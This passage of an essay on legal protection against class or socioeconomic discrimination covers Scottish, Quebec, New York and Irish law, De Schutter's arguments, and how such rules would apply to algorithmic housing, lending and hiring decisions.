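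A Scottish council that planned to rank all its housing applicants with an algorithm would probably have to consider the effect on poorer people first. This duty to consider inequality doesn't require a particular result, and it doesn't apply to private lenders or employers. The Act rules out private claims for breach of the duty, so an applicant whom the algorithm ranked too low couldn't sue for compensation on this basis, but could ask a court to review how the council decided to use it. British data protection law separately lets people contest significant decisions that a computer has made alone and ask for a person to review them.

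### Quebec's protection of social condition

Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms bans private companies as well as the government from discriminating by "social condition". The province's human rights commission defines social condition as a rank, position or class that others attribute to a person, mainly because of income, occupation and education. The word "attribute" is useful when an algorithm makes the decision, because a model may also infer a person's class.

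De Schutter reports that courts applying the ban have repeatedly ruled that landlords can't turn away people on social assistance on the assumption that they won't be able to pay. The courts have extended this to people with insecure work, such as freelance writers. In another case, a court found that a company had discriminated against a woman on social assistance by refusing to complete a purchase contract with her because it assumed that, without a job, she would have more time to cause trouble.

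Since September 2023, Quebec has also required companies to tell people when a decision about them is fully automated. On request, a company must disclose the personal information it used and the main factors behind the decision, and let the person put their case to an employee who can review it. If a screening program rejected a tenant for receiving social assistance, she could find out why and bring a discrimination claim. The cases De Schutter cites all concern human decisions and are more than 20 years old, so it's unclear how a court would treat a model that combined dozens of weaker clues.

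### Should socioeconomic disadvantage be a protected ground?

De Schutter argues that the law should forbid class discrimination, because prejudice against poor people is common and reinforces itself. In a French experiment he cites, employers discriminated against applicants whose CVs contained signs of poverty, such as an address in a temporary shelter, at a net rate of 30%. People who expect such treatment have less reason to train for better jobs, which then seems to confirm the prejudice. A hiring model trained on these employers' decisions would discriminate in the same way.

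Critics reply that poor people are a varied group with no shared identity, and that a person can stop being poor. De Schutter accepts this in principle but points out that poverty is hard to escape. People can also change their religion or marital status, yet many discrimination laws protect both.

A more serious objection is that the acceptable level of inequality is a political question, so poor people should seek change through elections rather than the courts. De Schutter answers that the rich have too much political influence for that to work. He cites a study of 136 countries from 1981 to 2011, which found that the rich gained political power relative to the poor as income inequality rose. Even if he is right, judges would still need a way to decide when a disadvantage becomes unlawful.

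Prices and credit are the hardest cases for a law against class discrimination, because a simple ban on disadvantaging the poor would make much of ordinary commerce illegal. Shops charge everyone for bread, and lenders lawfully refuse people who can't repay. De Schutter argues that governments have a duty to keep essentials such as water, food and healthcare affordable. For everything else, he would still forbid sellers to refuse people who can pay. In Philadelphia, for example, 67% of landlords would not consider tenants with housing vouchers, although the voucher covers part of the rent. New York City bans such refusals by protecting any lawful source of income.

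Under the second answer, a court can decide a case by asking whether the company checked this person's ability to pay or assumed that people like her can't pay. Algorithms make this distinction harder to apply, because every statistical forecast relies on what happened to other people. If the law banned relying on other people's outcomes altogether, lenders might stop lending to people with little credit history.

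A better approach may be to let the lender justify each factor it uses, as indirect discrimination law already does for other grounds. The lender would have to show that the factor predicts repayment and that fairer evidence would not predict it nearly as well. It could easily defend using an applicant's take-home pay, but would find a postcode harder to defend if the applicant had offered ten years of rent receipts.

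De Schutter also wants the law to require reasonable accommodation, which means adjusting a rule to a poor person's circumstances. He cites a UN committee's decision against Belgium, where the law let a landlord end an older tenant's lease. The tenant had a limited income, had lived in the flat for 25 years and had always met his obligations. For an automated system, reasonable accommodation could mean letting staff set a score aside when someone's situation is unusual.

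The wording of a new protected ground would determine whether richer people could use it too. If the law protected "property" or "social condition" in general, a wealthy student might challenge an admissions model that gave extra credit for a fee waiver. De Schutter therefore prefers "socioeconomic disadvantage", which only poorer people could use, but it would not protect the executives whom a GPT-5 model ranked below service workers with the same medical need. Whether they deserve protection depends on whether the aim is to keep status out of such decisions or to help people who have less.

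Any version of the law would also need a way to prove discrimination, since companies seldom record their customers' class. An Irish bill from 2021, still before parliament when De Schutter wrote, lists circumstances rather than giving a single definition of class. They include poverty, source of income, level of education, address, homelessness, employment status and accent. An auditor could test a hiring or speech system for discrimination on most of these grounds, for instance by changing the address on an application or the accent in a recording.
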